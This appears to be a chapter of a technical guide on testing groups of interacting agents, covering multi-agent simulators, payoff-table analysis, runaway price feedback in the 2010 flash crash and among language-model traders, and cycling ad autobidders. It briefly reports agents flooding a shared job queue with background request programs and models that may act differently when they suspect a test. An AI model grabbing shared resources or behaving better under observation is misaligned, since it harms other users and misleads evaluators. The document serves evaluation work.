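A tester can often start from an existing platform. ABIDES, a simulator by Byrd and colleagues, models a stock exchange with messages based on Nasdaq's. It can replay a past day's trading or simulate agents that respond to one another. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) uses it to compare the two methods on the same data. In a replay, the recorded traders cannot react to the agent under test, so it is in effect another single-agent test.

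Concordia, a platform from Google DeepMind, simulates situations described in words, such as a strike or a negotiation between villages. Agents write what they want to do. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) explains that a language model called the Game Master then works out the effects, writes what each agent observes, updates the facts of the world and advances the clock. Agents can therefore attempt things the designer never thought of. However, the Game Master may produce different effects for the same action in different runs, so the environment is not deterministic, and some apparent failures may be the Game Master's mistakes.

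Magentic Marketplace simulates a market in which assistants shop for customers and other agents sell for businesses. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, ran it with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. An assistant can search, send messages, receive offers and pay. The researchers score each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price,

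where fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer required and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. Adding up the utilities gives the group outcome for customers, though it leaves out the businesses' profits.

When each assistant received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. Results were worse when assistants had to search for themselves, and they worsened further when the search returned more options. Going from three results to a hundred cut customers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

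Assistants also strongly preferred the first offer to arrive. They chose it 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast businesses. The advantage was sometimes smaller, such as 60% against 13.3% for GPT-4.1 with the contractors. A tester could detect this preference by showing one assistant three equally good offers, but that test wouldn't show the effect on the market, where businesses may come to compete on speed instead of price or quality. The researchers expect this effect but did not observe it, because their agents did not learn from one purchase to the next.

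### Choosing the counterparts

An agent's score depends heavily on the agents it meets. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten small and medium-sized open models play five classic games against one another. In Chicken, each player either dares or gives way, and both do badly if both dare. IBM's Granite 4.1 model with 8 billion parameters dared in 96% of rounds, while the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion never did. Testing an agent against one of these models would therefore reveal little about how it would do against the other sizes. The results were also noisy, and the researchers needed about 150 runs per pairing before additional runs stopped revealing new differences between models.

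Scripted counterparts are the simplest choice. They can refuse every offer, break every promise or copy the other agent's last move, and they follow the same rule in every run. This makes it easier to see what the agent under test is responding to, but an agent that copes with every script may still fail against a counterpart that adapts.

Developers can also tune an agent to the partners they test it with, even unintentionally. Melting Pot, a set of more than 80 test scenarios for agents that learn by trial and error, guards against this by holding some partners back. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates the physical world and its rules from the "background population" of other agents. Agents may practise in the world as much as they like, but they don't meet the background population until the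 test (*Melting Pot 2.0*, 2022).

The number of unfamiliar partners matters too. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic. Melting Pot covers three situations:

- In visitor mode, the agents under test are a minority among unfamiliar agents and have to fit in with their habits.
- In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar agents.
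- In universalization mode, every agent is a copy of the one under test.

The main score covers only the agents under test, but Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring how well the background agents do with and without them. This would reveal an agent that does well by making others do worse. They also found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with unfamiliar agents than those trained to maximise their own reward. Good results within a familiar team may therefore depend on behaviour that only that team shares.

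A 2024 contest on Concordia used the same approach with language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report that 25 teams built agents by writing code around the same small model, Gemma 2, and that the organisers then tested these agents in new scenarios with new partners. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and several entrants said their agents had done much better during development. Some of the new partners were uncooperative, so the final tests may simply have been harder. Gemma 2 is also far behind current models, so the score is weak evidence about today's agents.

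### When every agent is a copy

The easiest way to fill a simulation with language-model agents is to run many copies of one model. Anthropic found that such copies often make the same choice even when they have countless options. In one experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment to build a computer game together. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, and named it "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents could build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

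This similarity can be harmful when agents share something scarce. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. An agent that did this alone might have got its jobs through sooner, but when they all did it, hardly any jobs got through. Similarity may not have been the cause, since different models might have come up with the same tactic. Repeating the test with a mixture of models would help settle this.

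Copies can also make a group look safer than it is, because they tend to share conventions. The GPT-3.5 copies in the driving experiment, for example, rarely failed until they had learned different rules. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. It still expects them to be more alike than people are. An all-copies group and a mixed group are worth testing separately, because either may pass a test that the other fails.

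### Which mix of agents would persist

A tester chooses the first mix of agents, but users may later switch to whichever agents serve them best. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys a method for working out which mix they might settle on. The tester picks a few strategies, simulates each combination many times, and enters each strategy's average result in a payoff table. The tester then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a mix in which no user could do better by switching alone.

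Suppose that users' agents meet in pairs at a job queue and can be polite or pushy. The table shows how many jobs an agent completes in a day, with invented numbers:

| Agent | Meets a polite agent | Meets a pushy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 6 | 4 |
| Pushy | 8 | 2 |

If everyone is polite, each agent completes six jobs a day. But a user who switches to a pushy agent would get eight, so this arrangement won't last. The possible gain of two jobs is called the regret, and at an equilibrium it is zero. If a share p of the agents are pushy, a polite agent completes 6(1 − p) + 4p = 6 − 2p jobs on average and a pushy one 8(1 − p) + 2p = 8 − 6p. These are equal when p is one half. Pushy agents do better below that share and polite ones above it, so users who copy whoever is doing better will move towards an even split. Each agent then averages five jobs a day, rather than the six that a test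 with only polite agents would have predicted.

Researchers have applied the method to much larger cases, including a 2003 tournament in which trading agents ran simulated supply chains. There it helped explain repeated bouts of ruinous price cutting. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten agents, each choosing from three strategies, can combine in 3^10 = 59,049 ways, or 66 if only the number of agents using each strategy matters. At 150 runs each, those 66 combinations would need 9,900 runs, which is easy with rule-based agents but expensive with language models.

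The table also contains only the strategies the tester thought of, so an equilibrium between polite and pushy agents may no longer hold when someone introduces a third kind. Wellman and colleagues therefore describe a process in which the tester repeatedly looks for a new strategy that beats the current mix, adds it to the table and solves the game again. They also caution that the payoffs are noisy estimates and that the simulator may misrepresent the real situation.

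### Do simulations predict deployment?

There are good reasons to doubt that simulation results carry over to deployment. The simulated agents may be unrealistic, the models may recognise that they are in a test, and the other agents may have changed by the time anyone deploys the tested agent.

Checking whether a simulation reproduces known real-world patterns can reveal unrealistic behaviour. *Fast Agent-Based Simulation Framework with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits an early model, the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market, as the first to reproduce several known patterns in traders' behaviour. A match is encouraging, but *Agentic Microphysics* points out that a model may reproduce an outcome because its designers built it in. A better check uses patterns that were not used in the design, such as how the system responds to a disturbance.

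The simulated town did poorly on such checks. When Regmi and colleagues raised the number of arriving tourists twelvefold between conditions, businesses' revenue rose 4.62 times, but total wages hardly moved and owners changed only about 0.3% of menu prices. The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents out of 100. These agents spent 3–4% of the money over the next two weeks or so, whereas human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

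The simulation therefore fails as a model of people in Pokhara. But a company that planned to let these agents run shops would want to know that they rarely change prices or wages, even though people would behave differently. It would also need to know whether the agents or the set-up caused this. Agents used the pricing tool only about 18 times in some 28,000 tool calls per run, and Regmi and colleagues did not test whether reminding them that owners can raise wages would change their behaviour.

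When the researchers replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they compared changed, and median wealth fell by 22.9%. Some of this may be due to technical settings, because gpt-oss-20b worked only after they gave it more room for its answers and made other changes. Testers should therefore not assume that a result from one model holds for another without new runs. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though with only six paired runs a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

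A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in deployment, so a pass is weaker evidence than it looks. It may also behave worse, taking risks in an obvious game that it would not take with real money. Testers can read the agents' reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare runs that contain such remarks with runs that don't, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down. They can also make the test more like real work. Regmi and colleagues found that this mattered when they checked whether gpt-oss-20b could use its tools. A quick check with three tools found no failures, although the model was failing in the full simulation, and they concluded that such checks must replay recorded requests from real runs.

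Counterparts that change over time are the hardest problem, because no one can simulate a model that does not yet exist. Users can also switch between existing models as they learn what works. Mammadli and colleagues tried several programs that choose which model to send into each round of a game. The most successful program based its choices only on the results of earlier rounds, but it still did worse than the best single model. Testers can include such switching in the simulation, add new strategies to the payoff table, and keep the scenarios to rerun whenever a common counterpart is updated.

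## Testing for runaway feedback, with evidence from trading

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen followed the prices until he saw the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97.

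Both rules made some sense. Eisen supposed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller, and that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed a markup to cover buying it from someone else. A test of either program alone would have found nothing wrong. With the rival's price fixed at $100, profnath's program would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook's $127.06, and neither price would have changed again.

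When the two programs respond to each other, each round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. This number is the loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one pass through all the agents. A price that starts at $100 reaches about $1,080 after ten rounds, $125,000 after thirty and $23.4 million after fifty-two, just over seven weeks at one round a day. Applying the two rules in turn to the first price of $1,730,045.91 gives bordeebook a price of $3,536,674 two rounds later, within two dollars of the price Eisen saw.

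The prices would have run away even with a smaller markup, only more slowly. Since 1/0.9983 is about 1.0017, any markup above about 0.17% would have sent them up, and any markup below that would have sent them slowly down towards zero.

### Loop gain with many agents

With more than two agents, a disturbance can travel by many routes at once, so a tester can't simply multiply two numbers. The usual method starts from a resting point, a state in which no agent would change what it is doing. Suppose something pushes the agents slightly away from it. If the push is small, each agent's response is roughly proportional to it, and

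next deviation = A × present deviation.

Each deviation is a list with one number per agent, and A is a matrix, or table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is how far agent i moves in the next round for each unit agent j moves in this one.

Any such matrix has certain patterns of deviation that keep the same proportions each round and are multiplied by a single number, called an eigenvalue. The pattern whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value eventually dominates the others. The disturbance grows each round if that absolute value is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1. A negative eigenvalue makes the group swing from one side to the other, and the same rule determines whether the swings grow.

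An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the group matters. Suppose that each trading agent sells 20 shares for every dollar the price fell in the last round, and that each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004. Each share sold by any agent then leads every agent to sell another 0.008 shares. Every entry in the matrix is therefore 0.008, and the largest eigenvalue for N agents is 0.008 × N. That is 0.008 for 1 agent, 0.8 for 100 and 1.2 for 150. A tester who ran 100 agents would see every disturbance fade away, and would have no warning that disturbances can grow with 150.

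The matrix describes only small disturbances. An agent with a rule such as "sell everything if the price falls 5%" doesn't react to a fall of 1%, so its entry in the matrix is zero until the fall reaches 5%. Even if every eigenvalue is below 1, a disturbance can also grow for several rounds before it shrinks, and it may do harm at its peak.

### The nudge test

A tester doesn't need to know the matrix, or to see inside the agents, to measure the loop gain:

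1. Run the agents together until their behaviour settles, and save the state of the simulation.
2. Start two runs from that state with the same random numbers. In one of them, nudge a single agent, for example by raising its price by 1%.
3. Let the other agents respond. Then compare the nudged agent's next action in the two runs, and divide the difference by the size of the nudge.
4. Continue for several more rounds. In most cases the growth from one round to the next approaches the size of the largest eigenvalue.
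5. Repeat with more agents and with faster updates.

Raising profnath's price by $1 raises bordeebook's by $1.27, which then raises profnath's own next price by $1.268. The test would give a clear result even if the two programs' prices had never settled, because the tester compares two runs instead of looking for a stable price.

Language-model agents give different answers to the same message, so the tester has to average over many pairs of runs and use a nudge large enough to stand out from the ordinary variation. It helps to try several sizes, because some rules only take effect past a threshold, and both directions, because agents may react to falls and ignore rises. Plotting the measured gain against the number of agents shows how close the planned group's gain is to 1. A group with a gain of 0.9 passes, but it magnifies a lasting disturbance tenfold before it settles, and a few more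 agents could push the gain above 1.

Faster updates matter because whatever calms a system usually takes time to act. In a market, buyers need time to notice that a share is cheap. If the agents can react to one another three times before those buyers arrive, they have three chances to make the price fall further.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated and published their findings that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited version of their summary.

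The trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Worries about European debt had already unsettled the market, and the value of waiting buy orders for E-minis had fallen by 55% since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. It finished in twenty minutes, while an earlier sale of that size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

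High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, were probably the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sped up. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly trading the same contracts with each other. The price fell 1.7% in those few seconds. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and when it resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

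The selling rule contained a feedback loop. If each contract the program sold changed hands m times within a minute, it would add m to the volume and lead the program to sell another 0.09 × m contracts in the next minute. That is less than one contract as long as m is below about 11, so the rule is cautious in a calm market but dangerous if other traders pass contracts around fast enough. A replay of a normal day's trading would not have revealed this danger.

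A second crisis hit individual shares at about 2:45. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible on its own, but so many firms paused at once that some orders could be filled only at placeholder prices nobody had expected to use. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds, all at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. A tester whose agents have safety stops should trigger all the stops in the same run and check that the rest of the system still works.

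### Who or what caused it

CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, disagreed with the regulators' emphasis on the large seller. Its reply (CME Group, 2010) pointed out that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes and made more than half of its sales while prices were rising. The second point agrees with the regulators' figures, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. CME Group (2015) still maintained that the futures market had not caused the crash.

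But the small share doesn't rule out the sale as the trigger, because in a group with a high loop gain, the trigger should make up only a small part of the final movement and the others' responses the rest. The small share does suggest that a slower sale would have been harmless, and that the same sale might have been harmless on a calmer day.

The fast traders seem to have behaved much as usual. *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records of every account's trades on the day of the crash and the three days before. It found no significant change in how the fast traders' holdings moved with prices while the market was falling. The fast traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 in the sale. Someone who had studied the fast traders from Monday to Wednesday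 could have described their behavior on Thursday well, but would not have seen a crash. Testers therefore need to vary the disturbance as well as the agents.

Another suspect was Navinder Sarao, a trader in London whom US authorities accused of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead others. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on the day of the crash, and that a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined the waiting orders millisecond by millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that spoofing had caused the crash. Sarao's orders were far from the current price, and such orders had little or no relation to later price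 movements. The data fitted the regulators' explanation, which was a large and clumsy sale in a nervous market.

Trading across several exchanges may have made the Flash Crash worse. Normally, some traders buy a share on the exchange where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive, which brings in buyers from elsewhere when one exchange has too few. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* presents evidence that this link between exchanges broke down. According to the researchers' summary for INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

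The five-second pause may not have caused the recovery, although the regulators and the exchange both credit it. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large fund tied to the same index had been reaching the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these reports as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. The labelling began shortly after the pause, so either event could have brought the buyers back, or the pause could have allowed the reports to catch up. The regulators did not consider data delays a main cause of the crash.

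To study these questions, researchers can easily run a simulation without the seller or without the pause, which they can't do with the real afternoon. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulated a large seller and counted a crash whenever the price fell by more than 5% in five minutes. Whether a crash occurred depended sharply on the seller's share of the trading volume and the time between its orders. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) simulated fast and slow traders together and traced the crashes to the fast ones, which used up the available orders, widening the gap between buying and selling prices, and tended to sell at the same moments because they reacted to the same events. These simulations show that the mechanism can cause a crash, but not that it caused the one in 2010.

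### Language-model traders

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, simulated trading by language-model agents. Such agents are slow. For example, TradingAgents, a widely used open-source design in which several model-run roles discuss each trade, took over four minutes per decision. To avoid calling a model for every decision, the researchers first asked the models a limited set of questions, then used the answers to run the simulation.

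The researchers showed each of three models a series of market snapshots. Each snapshot named the share and gave its recent prices and the agent's holding of 300 shares, and the model had to buy, sell or hold. The snapshots without news covered nine price changes over the last five minutes, from −6% to +6%, and two situations: the agent had just bought the shares, or it was down 3% on them. Each model answered nine times for each combination of price change and situation, three times for each of three companies. If a model sold in eight of the nine, its simulated agents sold with 89% probability in that state. For states in between, the researchers interpolated linearly between the nearest measured probabilities.

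The models reacted very differently to price changes. DeepSeek (deepseek-v4-flash) sold 89% of the time after a 6% fall when it was already losing money. Gemini (gemini-3.5-flash) often bought after a fall if its shares were newly bought, but sometimes sold if it was losing money. Luna (gpt-5.6-luna) never traded on price changes alone. None of this is obviously wrong for a single investor, and many people would accept an assistant that cuts its losses.

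The simulated market had one stock with a constant true value of $100. "Value traders" bought 80 shares a second for each dollar the price was below $100. Each share bought or sold moved the price by $0.0004 at first and by up to five times as much when prices were jumpy. In a calm market, a price $1 too low therefore rose by 80 × $0.0004 = 3.2 cents in the next second. The gap shrank by 3.2% each second, so the market was stable without the agents.

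Each agent made a decision every four minutes, at a different moment from most of the others, and when it sold, it sold all its shares in one order. The researchers then disturbed the market with a large sale like the one in 2010, with no attacker involved. The smaller of the two sales they tested was 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The value traders will buy that many only once the price is $2.50 below the true value, and the simulated price did fall by 2.6%.

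This sale became a flash crash (a fall of at least 5%) in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents in the market and 94% with 300. The same arithmetic roughly explains why the change is so abrupt. Selling another 200 shares a second would take the price to $5 below its true value, and 160 agents would supply those shares if they all sold within one four-minute cycle. Since not every agent sells, the group needs to be somewhat larger. Gemini agents caused a crash in 58% of runs with 600 agents and 92% with 800, while Luna agents never made any difference.

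The larger sale, 220,000 shares in five minutes, lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell by 35.9%, because they sold before the value traders had absorbed the earlier orders. Giving the agents faster models would therefore make this failure worse.

Other changes also limited the fall. The 400 agents deepened it to only 11.2% when each agent split its sale into four orders spread over the cycle, and to 12.8% when the group was a mixture of the three models. With twice as many value traders, the smaller sale caused a fall of 2.2%, well short of a crash. Agents seem able to turn a small sale into a crash only in a thin market, one with few buyers for its size.

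An agent's instructions can matter as much as its model. Wang and Saxena added a sentence to each prompt describing the investor as a day trader, a retiree, a momentum trader (who follows the direction of prices) or one of two other types. With this mix, 400 Luna agents turned the smaller sale into a crash in every run, which they had never done with the plain prompt. A developer who had found Luna safe in testing would have to repeat the test for every kind of customer.

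The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Nine answers per state is a small sample, and when Wang and Saxena resampled them, the crash rate ranged from 40% to 100% for 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0% to 100% for 800 Gemini agents. They also checked their shortcut against live model calls only in a scenario with an attacker, and their market is simple, with no high-frequency traders. But agents deepened the larger crash in every variation of the market they tried. A tester could use the same shortcut for a cheap first search before running live agents.

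### Limits and pauses

The booksellers' programs lacked what Eisen calls a sanity check. A maximum price of $200 in either program would have stopped the climb there. The price would still have been too high, but by far less. Such a limit stops the growth without lowering the loop gain near the resting point. Adding one is often easier than finding and fixing every loop.

Wang and Saxena tried several limits on their agents. An order freeze stopped all new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price fell in one minute by more than three times its typical one-minute variation in a calm market. Position and loss limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. Both were simple rules outside the language model, so they worked without waiting minutes for the model to respond. US and EU rules already require trading firms to have controls of this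 kind. The researchers also simulated the rule that US exchanges use to pause trading in large companies' shares. It keeps the price within 5% of its average over the last five minutes, and stops trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds.

| Deepest fall in price, on average | Smaller sale | Larger sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, no limits | 6.7% | 17.3% |
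| With the order freeze | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| With position and loss limits | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| With both | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| With the exchange's pause only | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The order freeze removed the agents' effect on both sales, and the position and loss limits removed nearly all of it. The exchange's pause helped only with the larger sale. Its price band follows a five-minute average, so a fall that takes several minutes lowers the band too. A pause that ended one crash in 2010 may miss a slower one, so testers should try disturbances of different speeds.

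Stop-loss orders, a popular safety device, made matters far worse. A stop-loss order sells automatically when the price reaches a set level, which protects a single investor from further losses. When the researchers gave each agent a stop-loss at 3%, the price fell by more than half after the larger sale in all 150 runs, even with the order freeze, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. The first agents' sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses, and those sales triggered more. The loss limit in the table used the same 3% threshold, but it made the agent stop trading instead of selling.

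Limits can also stop trading when nothing is wrong, so a tester should run them on quiet days too. In an hour with no disturbance, the order freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because their own trading moved the price. Raising the threshold from three times the typical variation to five times reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. The researchers also tested whether a freeze traps investors in a share that really is losing value, using true bad news that lowered the share's value by 8%. Without limits, the agents' selling pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and their investors did worse than if they had held on. With both limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

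### Measuring feedback from a log

A tester can't nudge agents on a live platform that belongs to someone else, but may be able to get a log of when things happened. The branching ratio, written n, is a way to measure feedback from such a log. It is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers, where an event could be a price change, an order or a message. One event from outside triggers n others, which trigger n² more, and so on, so the total is

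1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n).

The branching ratio, n, is in effect the loop gain counted in events. One outside event leads to two events in all if n is 0.5, ten if n is 0.9 and a hundred if n is 0.99. If n is 1 or more, the total has no finite value. As *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014) explains, n is also the share of all events that were triggered by other events rather than by outside news.

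Since a log doesn't record which event triggered which, researchers have to infer n from how events cluster in time. They usually fit a Hawkes process, a model first applied to earthquakes and their aftershocks, in which each event makes others more likely for a while. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, offer a shortcut. Count the events in many equal stretches of time, take the mean and the variance of the counts, and calculate

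n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance).

If events are independent, the variance equals the mean and n is 0. If the mean is 10 and the variance is 1,000, n is about 0.9. The stretches must be much longer than the time over which one event influences another.

How long to watch for reactions was central to a dispute about markets. Filimonov and Sornette estimated n for the E-mini and found that it had risen between 1998 and 2010, which they attributed to automated trading. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, found that it had stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. They argued that the earlier method missed slow reactions because it used only half-hour windows and assumed that influence fades quickly. As trading sped up, more of the reactions fell inside the window, so the estimate rose although n had not changed. To check this, they generated artificial data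 in which n was always 1 but reactions became faster over the years. The earlier method, applied to these data, produced estimates that were below 1 and rose over time, much like the published ones.

But estimates near 1 may also be wrong. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) shows that trading is busier at some times of day for outside reasons, and that a method can count this pattern as feedback if it doesn't fully remove it. Hardiman and colleagues had adjusted for the time of day, but *Apparent criticality* argues that such patterns are very hard to remove. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review, presents both sides without choosing between them.

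The same problem would arise with language-model agents. If a hundred agents all check their calendars at nine o'clock, the log will contain a burst of messages that looks as if the agents triggered one another. A simulation avoids this because the tester can keep outside events steady. The tester can then compare the branching ratio with the result of the nudge test to find which window length gives the right answer. On a live platform, it is safer to use the same method and window every week and watch for a rise in n than to draw conclusions from whether n is 0.8 or 0.95.

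## Testing for cycles and unpredictable swings, with evidence from ad auctions

Agents that never settle may swing back and forth within limits instead of escalating as the two booksellers' prices did. In 2002, advertisers could bid for a place beside the results for a search keyword through Overture, which Yahoo later bought. The highest bidder got the top position and paid its own bid for each click. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) gives the example of a click worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another. The first bids $0.60 and the second bids $0.61. The first can't profitably go higher, so it drops to the minimum of $0.05, which still gets it second place. The second then drops to $0.06, and they outbid each other a cent at a time until they are back at $0.60 and $0.61.

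Overture offered a program that automatically raised an advertiser's bid in one-cent steps to get the best position within the advertiser's maximum, and lowered the bid whenever it could do so without losing that position. When two advertisers used such programs, a chart of their bids showed a sawtooth pattern of slow rises and sudden drops. Edelman and Ostrovsky examined bids on 1,000 top keywords over the year ending in June 2003, and saw this pattern for most keywords at most times. Each program stayed within its owner's maximum and avoided overpaying, so each would have passed a test if run alone. But when two advertisers competed for the top position, the one who valued it more held it only about half the time.

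Overture may have lost money too. If the price in the example spends equal time at each step from $0.05 to $0.60, it averages about $0.33. For keywords with at least ten bidders, Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated that an auction designed to encourage honest bids would have raised revenue by at least 7%. For the average keyword, the same method gave an estimate about a third below Overture's actual revenue, so the evidence of a loss applies only to keywords with many bidders.

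### How an autobidder works

Today's autobidders usually aim for a return on spending. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google, describes an advertiser who wants as many purchases as possible at an average cost of no more than $2 each. If the autobidder predicts 10% of clicks on an ad will lead to a purchase, a click is worth $0.20. The autobidder multiplies all such values by a single number, its multiplier, and bids the results. The study mainly covers auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

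Suppose an autobidder with a multiplier of 1 wins two items worth 8 in total and pays 7 for them. It could pay 8 and still meet its target. A third item is worth 7 but costs 8. If the autobidder raises its multiplier to 7/6, it bids about 8.17 for that item and wins it. It has then paid 15 for items worth 15, which exactly meets its target.

The autobidder finds the right multiplier by feedback, much as a thermostat finds the right amount of heating. Paes Leme and colleagues write the rule as

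dm_i/dt = U_i(m).

Here m_i is bidder i's multiplier, dm_i/dt is its rate of change, and m is the list of all bidders' multipliers. U_i(m) is the value of what bidder i wins minus what it pays, with values scaled so that the target is one unit of value per dollar. The multiplier rises when the bidder is beating its target (U_i is positive) and falls when the bidder is missing it (U_i is negative). The bidders affect one another because each one's payments depend on the others' bids.

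### Two bidders settle, but three may not

Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two such bidders always settle. The proof assumes that the multipliers change continuously and stay within limits, and that each item is a tiny part of the total.

The two bidders can settle on different multipliers depending on where they start. Suppose there are two items, which bidder 1 values at 2 and 1 and bidder 2 values at 1 and 2. If both multipliers are 2, each bidder wins its favourite item and pays 2 for it, so neither multiplier changes. But the slightest difference between the multipliers leads to a lopsided result. For example, bidder 1 may end with a multiplier of 1 and bidder 2 with one just above 2. Bidder 2 then wins both items and pays 3 for a value of 3, while bidder 1 wins nothing and pays nothing. Both bidders are still exactly on target, but the total value has fallen from 4 to 3.

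With three bidders, the multipliers may never settle at all. In the researchers' example, which resembles rock-paper-scissors, the bidders value three items as follows:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bidder 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

At first, each bidder wins its favourite item, and the only other interested bidder sets the price. If bidder 1's multiplier rises, item 2 becomes more expensive, so bidder 2 misses its target and lowers its multiplier. That makes item 3 cheaper, so bidder 3 raises its multiplier and item 1 becomes more expensive. Bidder 1 then has to lower its multiplier, which sets off the opposite changes and eventually leads it to raise its multiplier again.

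As long as each bidder keeps its favourite item, the rule reduces to

dm₁/dt = 2 − m₃, dm₂/dt = 2 − m₁, dm₃/dt = 2 − m₂.

All three multipliers could stay at 2, but a small imbalance between them swings round the ring and grows by about 65% per unit of time, which means the loop gain is above 1. Once the swings are large, bidders win and lose other items, which limits further growth. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated a version in which the values varied around these averages. Runs from three random starting points all ended in the same repeating pattern, a limit cycle.

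If any one of the three bidders leaves, the other two settle, so a tester who ran every pair would pass all three and miss the cycle. Testing every group of three would not be enough either, because a ring of five bidders also cycled. A ring of four settled, with high and low multipliers alternating around it. Each bidder lowers its multiplier when the previous bidder's rises, and raises it when the previous bidder's falls. A change that travels around the ring therefore comes back reversed if the number of bidders is odd, but comes back in its original direction and reinforces itself if the number is even. As a result, adding an agent can start or stop a cycle.

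Removing a bidder from the ring of five breaks the loop, so tests of smaller groups from that ring would probably find nothing. Testing every possible group soon takes many runs, since ten different agents can form 120 groups of three and 252 groups of five. An approach that needs fewer runs is to use the list of channels to draw an arrow from each agent to every agent it affects, then test all the agents in each closed loop together.

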